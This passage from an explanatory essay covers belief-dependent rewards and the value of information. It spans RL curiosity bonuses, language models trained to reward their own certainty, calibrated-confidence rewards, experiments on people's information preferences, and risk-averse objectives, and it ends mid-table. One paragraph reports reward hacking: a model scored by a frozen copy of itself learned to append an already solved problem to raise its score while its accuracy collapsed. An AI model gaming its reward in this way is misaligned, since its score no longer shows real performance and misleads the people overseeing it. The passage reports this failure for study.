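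Using the car's current distance as a potential removed this problem but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car loses the bonus again whenever it rolls back. When the potential was instead a smoothed record of the greatest distance the car had ever reached, the car learned to reach the flag sooner and didn't start avoiding it. This record can only rise, as the theorem for ordinary training requires. It is a rough measure of what the car has learned to do, and it doesn't depend on any belief.

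### The noisy television and the blank wall

The usual example of an agent that stares at random noise is one stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random. Lidayan and colleagues reproduce this with a bonus for prediction errors in a world of eight squares, with a reward of 1 at the far end. Near the start, the agent can watch television, which moves it at random between two squares. Its bonus is η/2 times the distance between the square it predicted and the square it reached.

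The agent predicts the result of any move perfectly after seeing it once, except in front of the television. There it is wrong half the time however long it watches, so it collects η/4 per step. When η is 4, this comes to 1 per step, as much as the reward at the far end. When η was 4 or higher, the agent reliably ended up watching television and earned almost none of the real reward.

Lidayan and colleagues then replaced the bonus with two potentials. One was the error of a fixed model already trained on the squares near the start, and the other was the agent's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of moves. Over 20 training runs, the agent found the reward sooner than without a bonus and didn't get stuck.

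Rewarding an agent instead for correctly predicting the next observation can keep it in front of a blank wall. Lidayan and colleagues attribute both failures to a mismatch between the bonus and the real value of a situation. A penalty for surprise is useful to a driverless car near erratic drivers, but if it covers everything unpredictable, the car will also avoid Times Square because of its unpredictable advertisements.

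If the agent's forecasts are accurate and its bonus is its surprise, measured by the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, the bonus it expects from looking is the entropy of its forecast. This bonus is concave but draws the agent to the television, while a bonus for predictability, which is convex, leaves it at the wall. Applying the curvature results carelessly would give the opposite answer in both cases, because the bonus depends on the belief before the observation, as in some of the planning problems, and here the agent also chooses what it will have to forecast.

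Rewarding information gain about a fixed unknown avoids both problems, but the agent can still waste time. Lidayan and colleagues point out that when a world is full of irrelevant things to learn, the amount of information an agent gains is a poor measure of how useful that information is.

### Language models rewarded for their own certainty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and then picks one. These probabilities are easy to read, and in 2025 several groups used them as a reward, hoping to train models without supplying correct answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of rewarding low entropy at this stage of training. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues took the same approach in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025).

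Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a related measure called *self-certainty*:

self-certainty = average of D(U, p) over the tokens of the answer

where p is the model's probabilities for the next token, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Self-certainty is a convex function of p, like negative entropy, but it rises much faster near certainty. If there were only two possible tokens, going from a probability of 0.9 to 0.99 would lower entropy by 0.39 bits and raise self-certainty by 1.59, and self-certainty has no upper limit.

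*No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that signals of this kind all measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a single output. This is different from a belief about whether the answer is right, because a model can put nearly all its probability on one way of continuing a sentence even when the sentence is false.

Zhao and colleagues trained their models on 7,500 math problems. Each model wrote seven answers to each problem, and training made the answers with above-average self-certainty more likely. The table compares this method with training on correct answers for one small model, Qwen2.5-3B.

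| Test | Before training | Rewarded for certainty | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (math) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval-O (reasoning about programs) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

Rewarding certainty worked almost as well as training on correct answers for math, and better for programming, which was not part of the training. The model became more certain of all its answers, but its certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of the model trained on correct answers.

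Zhao and colleagues also found that when a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to add an extra, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model prevented this. Rewarding low entropy instead of self-certainty led a smaller model to print the same character whatever the question.

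Training can collapse even when the current model does the scoring. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, later repeated the method on Qwen3-1.7B. Between training steps 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on math problems fell from 73.4% to zero. On a problem about the divisors of 284, the model at its best answered correctly with a self-certainty of 93.7. By the end of training, it overlooked the divisor 142 and gave a wrong answer with a self-certainty of 101.6.

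Lu and colleagues also saw accuracy fall to zero on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, although Zhao and colleagues had reported steady improvement on the same model. The two groups used different training settings, and it isn't clear which difference was responsible. To prevent the collapse, Lu and colleagues reward an answer only if it beats most of the other answers to the same problem at most levels of certainty, from its surest tokens to its least sure. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 39.2% on 12 benchmarks before training and 45.3% at the end of training with this reward. Ordinary certainty training reached 43.5% when they stopped it at its best point.

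He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards based on a model's own certainty or on agreement among its answers. Accuracy rose at first and later fell with all five. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Their analysis shows why the method can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose the reward is 1 for giving the model's own most common answer and 0 for any other, and a penalty of strength β limits how far the model moves in each round. If the most common answer starts with probability p, a full round of optimization raises it to

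p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.80 after one round and 0.92 after two, whether or not the answer is correct. Real training moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round.

To see this on individual problems, He and colleagues trained a model on one math problem at a time, rewarding low entropy. For 22 of 25 problems, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. For the other three, its answer changed between right and wrong. The model saw only the question and its own writing, so it had no outside evidence to gather. It could have learned something by reasoning for longer, and Zhao and colleagues' model did start to write longer answers, but He and colleagues' results suggest that the training mostly made the model more confident. This training changes the output probabilities directly,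 so the model resembles the earlier agent that could choose its own belief and became certain of whatever was convenient when rewarded for certainty.

Added confidence can still improve a model's score if the model usually leans towards the right answer. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems for which its most rewarded answers were mostly wrong. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not seen in training. They also found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse.

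The early gains may also be smaller than they look. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on training language models by reward, three of them about confidence rewards. They found that most gave starting scores far below the models' official ones, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly tested. Zhao and colleagues' smallest model scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training and 71.1% after, but it could not handle the chat format at first, so much of the gain must have come from learning the format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues observe that gains from training with little or no outside supervision appear mainly in the Qwen2.5 models, on a few math tests.

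The training algorithm may account for some of the added confidence. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave a model two options with equal average rewards, and training with GRPO, the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues used, shifted the model towards whichever option was already more likely. The opposite reward can also raise scores. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines an earlier finding that one Qwen model improved by 27.4% on MATH500 when training only encouraged higher entropy. If raising and lowering entropy can both improve a model's test score, the score is poor evidence about the effect of the reward's shape.

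### Stated confidence scored against the truth

A designer who has the correct answers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number and score that number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model give an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q. This equals 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is the proper score that the earlier recipe produced for the convex reward b².

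If an answer has probability p of being right, a model that honestly reports p as its confidence therefore has an expected reward of p². Suppose the model has committed to an answer with p = 0.5, and a free clue would move p to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The clue raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.41. If only correctness were rewarded, the clue could raise the expected reward only if the model could still change its answer.

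The correctness term is also necessary because, with the squared-error score alone, the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding the correctness reward to a logarithmic score doesn't solve this. With natural logarithms, a model whose best answer has an even chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it gives that answer with 50% confidence, and 0 if it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that combining the correctness reward with the squared-error score always favors the answer most likely to be right.

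They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, which they mixed with irrelevant ones. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs. The table gives accuracy and *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

| | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness and confidence reward |
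|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on the training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On math problems, the confidence reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%). Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from telling the model to think about its uncertainty. On the training task, giving that instruction alone to the model trained for correctness lowered its calibration error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

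A stated confidence is closer to a belief than self-certainty is, because its reward depends on whether the answer was right. Stated confidences still don't form a consistent set of probabilities, since on unfamiliar datasets the model's confidences in rival answers to the same question often added up to more than 1. The model also had no way to ask for the missing paragraphs, so it could learn to judge the evidence it was given but not to look for more.

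Several groups have since modified this approach:

- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that a model whose stated confidence starts out bunched around a few values doesn't try enough others for the reward to teach it much. Its remedy is to train the model to use a wider range of values first, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.
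- *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that the model states while it is still reasoning.
- *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the squared-error score with a reward based on entropy, which it first calibrates.
- *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats confidence as a bet on the answer, with large losses for being confidently wrong.

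### Information gained over several searches

Unlike the previous models, agents with a search tool can gather evidence by sending a query, reading the results, and deciding whether to search again. An earlier section described a system that rewards such an agent for reducing its uncertainty as it searches. Other designers use "information gain" to mean quite different things.

*Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an information gain reward that measures how much the retrieved text overlaps with the correct answer, so the reward does not depend on the model's beliefs. If the question is which city is the capital of Australia, a page that mentions Canberra earns the reward even if the model already knew the answer, and a page that only rules out Sydney earns nothing. The reward is still useful because it teaches the model to write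 queries that find the answer.

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to organize the search attempts from which the model learns, but the reward for each attempt is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) uses information gain to adjust how a student model learns, and trains the student only on text it generated, not on the search results.

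He and colleagues describe RLP, a method that comes closer to rewarding information gain in the statistical sense. The model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text, and it is rewarded for how much the reasoning improves the prediction. The prediction is scored against the token that actually comes next, so confidence alone earns no reward. The evidence here comes from the model's own reasoning.

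In a system called R-Zero, one model writes problems for another to solve, and receives the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident. Like entropy, this reward is highest when the solver is most uncertain. It is meant to produce problems of the right difficulty. The reward goes to the model that writes the problems, so it gives the solver no reason to avoid learning the answers.

### Would a trained agent turn down a free observation?

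No published experiment appears to offer an agent trained on these rewards a free observation and record whether it accepts. In Mountain Car and the lever games, the agent receives observations whatever it does. The models rewarded for certainty had no observations available, and in Damani and colleagues' experiment the researchers decided which paragraphs the model saw. Search agents choose whether to look, but they often have a limited number of searches, so an agent that stops early may only be saving searches.

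Damani and colleagues' task would need only a small change. After the model commits to an answer, the experimenter could offer it a missing paragraph, with no penalty for reading it, and let it revise its stated confidence but not its answer. A model that maximized the correctness reward should be indifferent to the offer, since the paragraph can no longer affect its answer. One that maximized the combined reward should accept. If the designer instead rewarded the entropy of an honestly stated confidence, the model should refuse.

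The agent would have to be offered the observation during training as well as in the final test. Training reinforces the choices an agent makes, so an agent that has never been able to accept or refuse an observation cannot have learned which choice earns more reward. Its first response to the offer would probably reflect habits from earlier training more than the shape of its reward.

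## Experiments with people: does one curve explain who wants to know?

Economists have often offered people information that can't change the outcome and recorded whether they take it. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with trained agents. If each person's belief reward had a single curvature, people with convex rewards would accept every such offer and people with concave rewards would refuse every one. Most people's choices roughly fit one of these patterns, but a sizable minority accept some offers and refuse others.

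### Psychological expected utility

The standard model for these choices is Caplin and Leahy's *psychological expected utility*. It has two dates. A person feels hope or dread while waiting at the first, and the outcome occurs at the second. *Information Greenhouse* (Chen, 2026) applies the model to a patient deciding whether to take a medical test. The patient's payoff at the first date is φ(v), where v is the patient's expected payoff at the second date and φ is increasing. If the second payoff depends only on health, and is 1 for good health and 0 for poor health, then v equals the probability b of good health, so φ is a belief reward.

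As with any belief reward, a patient who cannot use the result refuses the test if φ is concave, takes it if φ is convex, and is indifferent if φ is linear.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) report in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* that Kőszegi extended the model to many periods and used it to study how patients request medical information. Such work usually considers one patient with one starting belief. But curvature is a property of the whole curve, so the model also predicts what the same patient would do with other tests and other starting beliefs.

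### Clues about a ten-dollar lottery

In *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023) tested 700 people in a laboratory. Each person held a raffle ticket and won $10 if its last digit and the roll of a ten-sided die were both odd or both even, which gave them a 0.5 chance of winning. The experimenter rolled the die and covered it with a cup, so the outcome was already fixed, but nobody would learn it until they had spent about 30 minutes on unrelated questions.

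In the meantime, each person chose between two kinds of clue. The screen showed how likely each clue was to bring good or bad news, and the chance of having won given each kind of news, so nobody had to apply Bayes' rule. The table shows what people chose when one of the two clues revealed nothing. A different group faced each choice.

| Clue | Chance of a win after good news | Chance of a win after bad news | Share who took the clue | Average value placed on it |
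|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | 70% | 7.6 cents |
| Positively skewed | 1 | 0.33 | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Symmetric | 0.79 | 0.21 | 81% | 16.3 cents |
| Negatively skewed | 0.67 | 0 | 72% | 11.3 cents |

A *positively skewed* clue rarely brings good news, but when it does, the news is conclusive. Usually it brings bad news that leaves some hope. A *negatively skewed* clue usually brings good news that leaves some doubt, and rarely brings bad news, which is conclusive. When people chose between the two, 79% preferred the positively skewed clue.

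With a convex reward, nobody would refuse the full answer, and with a concave one, nobody would accept the skewed clue. Since 30% refused the full answer and only 13% refused the positively skewed clue, about 17% of people, at the least, seem to want the second without wanting the first. Neither curvature allows this. (The groups had fewer than 80 people each, so the 17% is a rough figure.)

In a second experiment, 250 people each made several choices, and 78% preferred the full answer to none. Masatlioglu and colleagues then offered the people who had refused it a positively skewed clue or a less informative symmetric one. People with a concave reward should prefer the less informative clue, but 30 out of 54 chose the skewed one. That is close to chance, so it is weaker evidence than the first experiment. A third of the people who had wanted the full answer chose a positively skewed clue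 over a more informative symmetric one, which people with a convex reward shouldn't do. Some of this is probably noise, since people who chose between positive and negative skew more than once were consistent only 65 to 79% of the time.

Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, reproduced the results from the original data and confirmed them with other statistical tests.

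### A curve that fits the lottery choices

Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that a preference for positive skew depends on the third derivative of the reward, not on whether the reward is convex or concave. Among equally spread clues, a person always prefers positive to negative skew if the slope of the reward is a convex function of the belief, as it is for the reward b³. Starting from a belief of 0.5, b³ gives an expected reward of 0.278 with the positively skewed clue in the table and 0.222 with the negatively skewed one. With b², both clues give 0.333.

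Negative entropy also gives the two clues equal value at 0.5, because it is symmetric. A simple desire for certainty therefore can't explain why most people preferred one to the other. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that two well-known economic models, one of them about suspense and surprise, also wrongly predict that people will be indifferent.

The reward b³ is convex, so it suits people who want the full answer. People who refuse the full answer but accept a positively skewed clue need a reward that is concave at low beliefs and convex at high ones. One example is

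ρ(b) = b + b(1 − b)(0.6 − b)

This reward rises all the way from 0 to 1, so the person always prefers a better chance of winning. It is concave up to about 0.53 and convex beyond. From a starting belief of 0.5, the person expects these rewards:

| Clue | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Positively skewed | 0.544 |
| None | 0.525 |
| Symmetric | 0.517 |
| Full answer | 0.500 |
| Negatively skewed | 0.489 |

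The person takes the positively skewed clue and refuses the other three. The curve is steepest near zero, so losing the last bit of hope hurts most, and the positively skewed clue cannot remove all hope.

With the same curve, someone whose starting belief is below 0.6 refuses the full answer, and someone who starts above 0.6 accepts it. Masatlioglu and colleagues found people who avoided information when their chance of winning was low and wanted it when the chance was high. A curve that bends both ways can produce this change, but a concave curve can't.

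### Medical results

Masatlioglu and colleagues also asked 626 people aged 40 or over about genetic tests for the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Everyone carries two copies of the relevant gene, and one variant lowers the risk while another raises it. Of those asked, 28% would refuse a test that identified both copies, and 29% would refuse one that looked only for the risky variant. Slightly fewer, 24%, would refuse the positively skewed test, which looked only for the protective variant.

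Among people who refused the full test, 19% would take the test for the protective variant and 4% would take the test for the risky one. A concave reward is therefore wrong for about a fifth of these people but fits most of them. The tests were hypothetical, and people tend to show more interest in hypothetical tests than in real ones.

Ganguly and Tasoff (2017), in *Fantasy and Dread*, offered real tests for two types of herpes virus and let people pay to avoid them. People were three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared type. In another experiment, they let people pay to learn a lottery result early, and larger prizes made people more likely to pay.

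Both results make sense if higher stakes multiply the whole reward curve, since this strengthens either a desire for information or an aversion to it. But the curve must then be convex for prizes and concave for infections.

Huntington's disease provides a harder test of the theory because researchers followed people's real choices for years. The disease is fatal, usually begins in early middle age and has no cure. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a DNA test can show whether they did. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk, none of whom had taken the test when they enrolled. Over ten years, about 7% took it, although the laboratory fee was only $200 to $300 and the result matters for decisions such as when to retire. When asked why they hadn't taken the test, 60% said an important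 reason was that they preferred to live with uncertainty. Only 20% said the financial cost was an important reason, and 8% said the time was.

A concave reward could explain the low rate, but it explains less well who took the test. A person who values entropy loses 1 bit by taking a perfect test at a risk of 50%, and 0.47 bits at either 10% or 90%, so resistance to the test should weaken as risk moves away from 50% in either direction. People were more likely to take the test after an examination had found signs of the disease. But risk also falls below 50% as people grow older without symptoms, and this did not lead more people to take the test. A concave curve that is not symmetric around 50% might fit better.

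If these people were Bayesian, no curve can explain what they said about their risk. Examiners were at least 99% sure that some of the untested people had the disease, but did not tell them. On average, people in this group put their own risk at 52%, and 11% of them said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

Oster and colleagues therefore prefer optimal expectations, the model of wishful thinking in which people can believe anything that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Let p be the risk of disease, Ω the loss to a sick person who has planned for a healthy life, and δ the weight on anticipation. For an untested person who chooses to believe in good health, the test is worth

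pΩ − pδ

The first term is the gain from better planning and the second is the loss of hope. With Ω = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the test is worth 0.05 at a risk of 50% and 0.08 at 80%, compared with 0.25 and 0.40 if anticipation didn't matter. So a small cost is enough to deter most people, and the test becomes more attractive as the risk rises. Anticipation in this model is linear in the belief, and people avoid the test because it takes away their freedom to choose what to believe. A low rate of testing alone is therefore not evidence of a concave reward.

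### Attitudes that no curve can produce

Even a reward curve that bends both ways can't produce every attitude to information. Eliaz and Spiegler use the fact that linear terms don't affect choices between signals. Subtracting the straight line that joins a reward curve's two ends therefore changes no choices, but it makes the reward zero when the agent is certain either way. A perfect test then has an expected reward of zero from any starting belief.

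It seems quite natural for a patient to want the whole truth when it is probably good and none of it when it is probably bad, but one curve can't explain both preferences. Suppose a patient who is nearly sure of being healthy, with a belief of 0.95, likes a perfect test at least as much as any other signal. One other signal moves the belief to 0.4 with probability 1/12 and to 1 otherwise. The reward is zero at certainty, so the perfect test has an expected reward of zero, and this signal has an expected reward of one twelfth of the reward at 0.4. The reward at 0.4 therefore can't be above zero. The same argument works for every other belief, so the curve is never above zero. The patient must then like the perfect test best from every starting belief, even when nearly sure of being ill.

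A person with the mixed curve from the lottery example prefers a perfect test to no test at a belief of 0.9, but prefers no test at 0.1. The theorem allows this because the perfect test is not this person's favorite signal at 0.9. A signal that moves the belief to 0.2 with probability 1/8, and to 1 otherwise, gives an expected reward of 0.908, compared with 0.9 for the perfect test and 0.873 for no test. No curve can produce a patient who prefers the whole truth to any softened version when confident but refuses it when worried.

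Eliaz and Spiegler's other example is a student choosing a thesis adviser. A lenient adviser praises every good thesis and a few poor ones, while a tough adviser criticizes every poor thesis and a few good ones. Greater leniency makes praise more frequent but less convincing. They prove that no curve can explain a student who, at every starting belief above 0.5, prefers the lenient adviser to an honest one and the honest one to the tough one.

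But the lenient adviser's opinions are negatively skewed, and most people in the lottery experiments preferred positive skew, so Eliaz and Spiegler's student may be less typical than they suppose. Their proof shows that no curve can produce the opposite ranking at every belief above 0.5, but a curve can produce it at a single belief, as the mixed curve does at 0.5.

Some experimental results are hard to explain with any curve. Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, presented the same kind of choice in two ways. People preferred to find out sooner when the outcome was already fixed but to wait when chance had yet to decide it, and they were willing to pay for their preference in both cases. *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* reports that most people chose to learn an uncertain value gradually but an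 uncertain probability all at once. If only the probabilities of the final outcomes mattered to people, these differences in presentation would have no effect.

Eliaz and Spiegler consider three ways to change the model. One is to drop expected utility, but they see no convincing principle for choosing a replacement. Another is to let the reward depend on the starting belief as well as the final one. They object that today's starting belief is yesterday's final belief, and that no choice could reveal how a person compares the same final belief reached from two different starting points.

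They favor the third, dropping Bayes' rule. In their example, a person treats every signal as perfectly reliable. If this person starts with a 0.2 belief in good health, even a coin toss presented as a test would move the belief to 0 or 1 with equal probability, raising it to 0.5 on average. A person who wants to believe in good health would welcome the coin toss, and one who wants to believe the opposite would refuse it. With Bayesian updating, choices between signals never reveal which of the two a person would rather believe.

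### Attention and the path of beliefs

In *Information Gaps*, Golman and Loewenstein (2018) let a person's utility depend on their beliefs and on how much attention they pay to them. An information gap is a specific question that the person is aware of but can't yet answer. In experiments reported in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021), people wanted an answer more if the question seemed important, if it had come up recently, or if they expected good news. How recently a question came up doesn't change the probability of any answer, so a reward that depends only on beliefs can't explain why recency matters.

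Suppose a patient's reward is (b − 0.7) times the attention the patient pays to the subject, and any test doubles that attention. A test then raises the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.4 at a belief of 0.9, and lowers it from −0.2 to −0.4 at a belief of 0.5. This patient welcomes every test when confident and refuses every one when worried, although the reward is linear in the belief for any fixed level of attention. Eliaz and Spiegler's proof doesn't apply, because the test changes attention as well as the belief.

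Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, make utility depend on the whole path of a person's beliefs over time. They distinguish two ways a person can like information. A *curious* person never gains by cutting off the flow of information. An *information-seeking* person prefers beliefs to be more spread out at every moment. Both require a reward that is convex in the belief at each moment, but convexity alone is not enough for either. Being information-seeking also requires that the person's utility be the sum of the rewards from different moments.

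Their main example, *peak-trough utility*, gives extra weight to the highest and lowest points on the path. Suppose a person in the lottery experiment has a linear reward at each moment, plus δₕ times the highest belief reached and δₗ times the lowest. This person values learning the full answer early the same as waiting. With the positively skewed clue, some winners first hear bad news, which lowers the average lowest belief from 0.25 to 0.208. With the negatively skewed clue, some losers first hear good news, which raises the average highest belief from 0.75 to 0.792. The person therefore prefers positive skew if δₕ + δₗ is negative. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove this condition in general for the linear case.

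But Gul and colleagues use *positive* weights to explain the *ostrich effect*, investors' tendency to check their accounts more often after the market rises than after it falls. With positive weights, another look is attractive when it may set a new high and unattractive when it may set a new low. An experiment they ran with Ozbay also points to positive weights. Among people with a preference, about 60% wanted good news to build up gradually, and about 58% wanted an immediate answer when the alternative was for bad news to build up gradually.

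So fitting both groups' experiments requires weights of opposite signs, at least when the reward at each moment is linear. Masatlioglu and colleagues object that the other experiment changed the chance of winning together with the skew, which makes it hard to tell whether people were responding to the chance or the skew. Their own experiments kept the chance fixed and are the better evidence on skew, but they don't explain how investors behave.

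Each of these models adds something an experimenter can't observe directly. In *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, Salonia (2025) proposes a way to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and updating rule together. The person chooses between *contingent menus* rather than between signals. A contingent menu specifies which options will be available later in each state of the world. Salonia proves what such choices would reveal if people don't update by Bayes' rule, and intends the result as a basis for designing experiments.

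### How many people fit each curvature

Another study by Masatlioglu and colleagues comes close to a count. They gave 600 people two short intelligence tests and asked them to guess their position among 100 others. Each person then ranked four kinds of feedback:

- no information;
- whether they had reached a position somewhat better than their guess, which is positively skewed;
- whether they had fallen to a position somewhat worse than their guess, which is negatively skewed;
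- the answers to both questions.

The ranking affected which feedback they received. Having both answers is more informative than having either one alone, so a person with a convex reward should rank both answers first, while a person with a concave reward should rank no information first.

Most people (58.2%) ranked getting both answers first, and 12% ranked getting no information first. The other 29.8% ranked one of the single answers first, usually the positively skewed one, which suggests a reward that is convex over some beliefs and concave over others. These figures probably overstate how many people have convex rewards, since some may have thought the feedback would be useful. They also cover only one starting belief per person, which is too few to show the shape of a whole curve.

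The same limit applies to a patient who refuses a test. If the patient is Bayesian, cares only about beliefs and has no use for the result, refusing a perfect test shows that the reward curve at the patient's present belief is above the straight line joining the curve's two ends. The refusal doesn't show whether the patient would also refuse a test that left some hope after bad news, or the same perfect test after a reassuring scan.

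## Choosing an objective that responds to uncertainty

A designer can choose the shape of an agent's reward, whereas economists have to infer the shape of a person's reward from the person's choices. Designers often want an agent to be cautious when it is unsure, or curious about what it doesn't know. Each of these goals can be expressed by several formulas, and formulas that look alike can have opposite effects on whether the agent seeks information.

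This example uses the sensor that is right 90% of the time and a starting belief b of 0.5. The agent's state reward is 1 if the machine is sound and 0 if it is faulty, and the agent can't act after a reading. A reading moves b to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so the last column of the table averages each objective's values at those two beliefs.

| Objective | As a function of b | Curvature | Before looking | After looking |
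|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | b | linear | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility, with utility equal to the square root of the reward | b | linear | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus variance | b² | convex | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Mean of the worst half of outcomes | larger of 0 and 2b − 1 | convex | 0 | 0.4 |
| Square root of expected reward | √b | concave | 0.707 | 0.632 |
| Mean plus standard deviation | b + √(b(1 − b)) | concave | 1.0 | 0.8 |

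The variance of a reward that is 1 with probability b and 0 otherwise is b(1 − b), so the mean minus the variance is b − b(1 − b) = b². The graph of the standard deviation, √(b(1 − b)), is a half circle, which is concave, and adding the linear term b leaves it concave.

To find the mean of the worst half, we list the outcomes from worst to best until their probabilities add up to 0.5, then average them. If b is below 0.5, the list has only faulty machines and the mean is 0. If b is higher, faulty machines make up 1 − b of the 0.5 and sound ones the remaining b − 0.5, so the mean is (b − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2b − 1. This measure is called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, in finance.

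Two of the objectives use a square root, in different places. Expected utility takes the square root of the reward in each state and then averages. This changes nothing here, where the rewards are 0 and 1, but it makes the agent more cautious when there are other payoffs. Suppose the agent could take a safe reward of 0.6 instead of running the machine. An agent that maximizes expected reward runs the machine if b is above 0.6, while the risk-averse agent runs it only if b is above √0.6, or about 0.775. The risk-averse agent's objective is still linear in the belief for each action, so a reading it can't use has no value to it.

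The other objective averages the rewards first and then takes the square root. At any one belief, it ranks actions exactly as expected reward does, because the square root is an increasing function. The agent therefore acts no more cautiously than a risk-neutral one. The root only affects how the agent compares the beliefs it might hold later, and makes it avoid the reading.

### Penalties for risk make information attractive

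The mean minus the variance and the mean of the worst half are both common objectives for making an agent cautious, but both also make it want a reading that it can't use. With the variance penalty, the agent would give up as much as 0.16 for the reading, although the machine is as likely to be faulty as before.

The reward has a variance of 0.25 before the reading and 0.09 after either result. The difference of 0.16 is the variance between the two possible beliefs, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent calculates its penalty after the reading, when that part of the risk has already been resolved. Looking therefore doesn't reduce the total risk, but it exempts most of it from the penalty.

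Most standard risk penalties behave this way. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) places the variance penalty and CVaR in one family. *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (Tao, Delage and Xu, 2025) gives a general form for many such measures, in which the risk is the expected value of some function of the loss and an adjustable number, with the number chosen to make that expected value as low as possible. For any fixed number, the expected value is linear in the belief, so the risk is a minimum of linear functions, which is concave. The agent's reward is the negative of the risk, so it is convex.

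For the variance, the adjustable number is a forecast m of the reward, because the variance is the smallest expected squared error any forecast can have. The mean minus the variance is therefore the maximum over m of the expected value of r − (r − m)², so this agent is again making a guess and being scored on it. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) proves the corresponding result for CVaR, which is the maximum of a finite set of lines, with no more lines than states. For the machine, the two lines are 0 and 2b − 1.

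*A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) gives the intuition that an outcome may be certain under each of two sets of probabilities and still be uncertain under a mixture of them. For example, a machine known to be sound carries no risk, and neither does one known to be faulty, but a machine that could be either does.

A quantile is an exception. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for the highest payoff it is at least 90% sure of getting. This is *value at risk*. In the machine example, it is the earlier threshold reward, which jumps from 0 to 1 at b = 0.9, so an agent at b = 0.95 will refuse a reading. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) notes that value at risk is much less sensitive to outliers than the expected value. Some people consider this a drawback and prefer CVaR, which accounts for the size of large losses.

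The variance penalty can also make an agent prefer a worse outcome. With weight k, the objective is b − kb(1 − b). At b = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.25k, which is negative if k is above 2. A wrecked machine has a mean and variance of zero, so its objective is zero. An agent that can't look would then rather wreck the machine than leave it alone, although a wreck is never better than the machine was. Tao and colleagues' definition of a monetary risk measure excludes this, because it requires that an outcome at least as good in every state never count as riskier. CVaR satisfies this requirement, unlike the variance penalty.

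### Whether the penalty comes before or after the reading

So far, the agent has applied the penalty to its belief after each reading and then averaged over the readings. A designer can also apply the penalty elsewhere in the calculation. The next table uses the worst-half rule and a starting belief of 0.8. A reading moves this belief to 0.973 with probability 0.74 and to 0.308 with probability 0.26. The agent still can't act on what it sees.

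| What the worst-half rule applies to | No reading | Reading |
|---|---|---|
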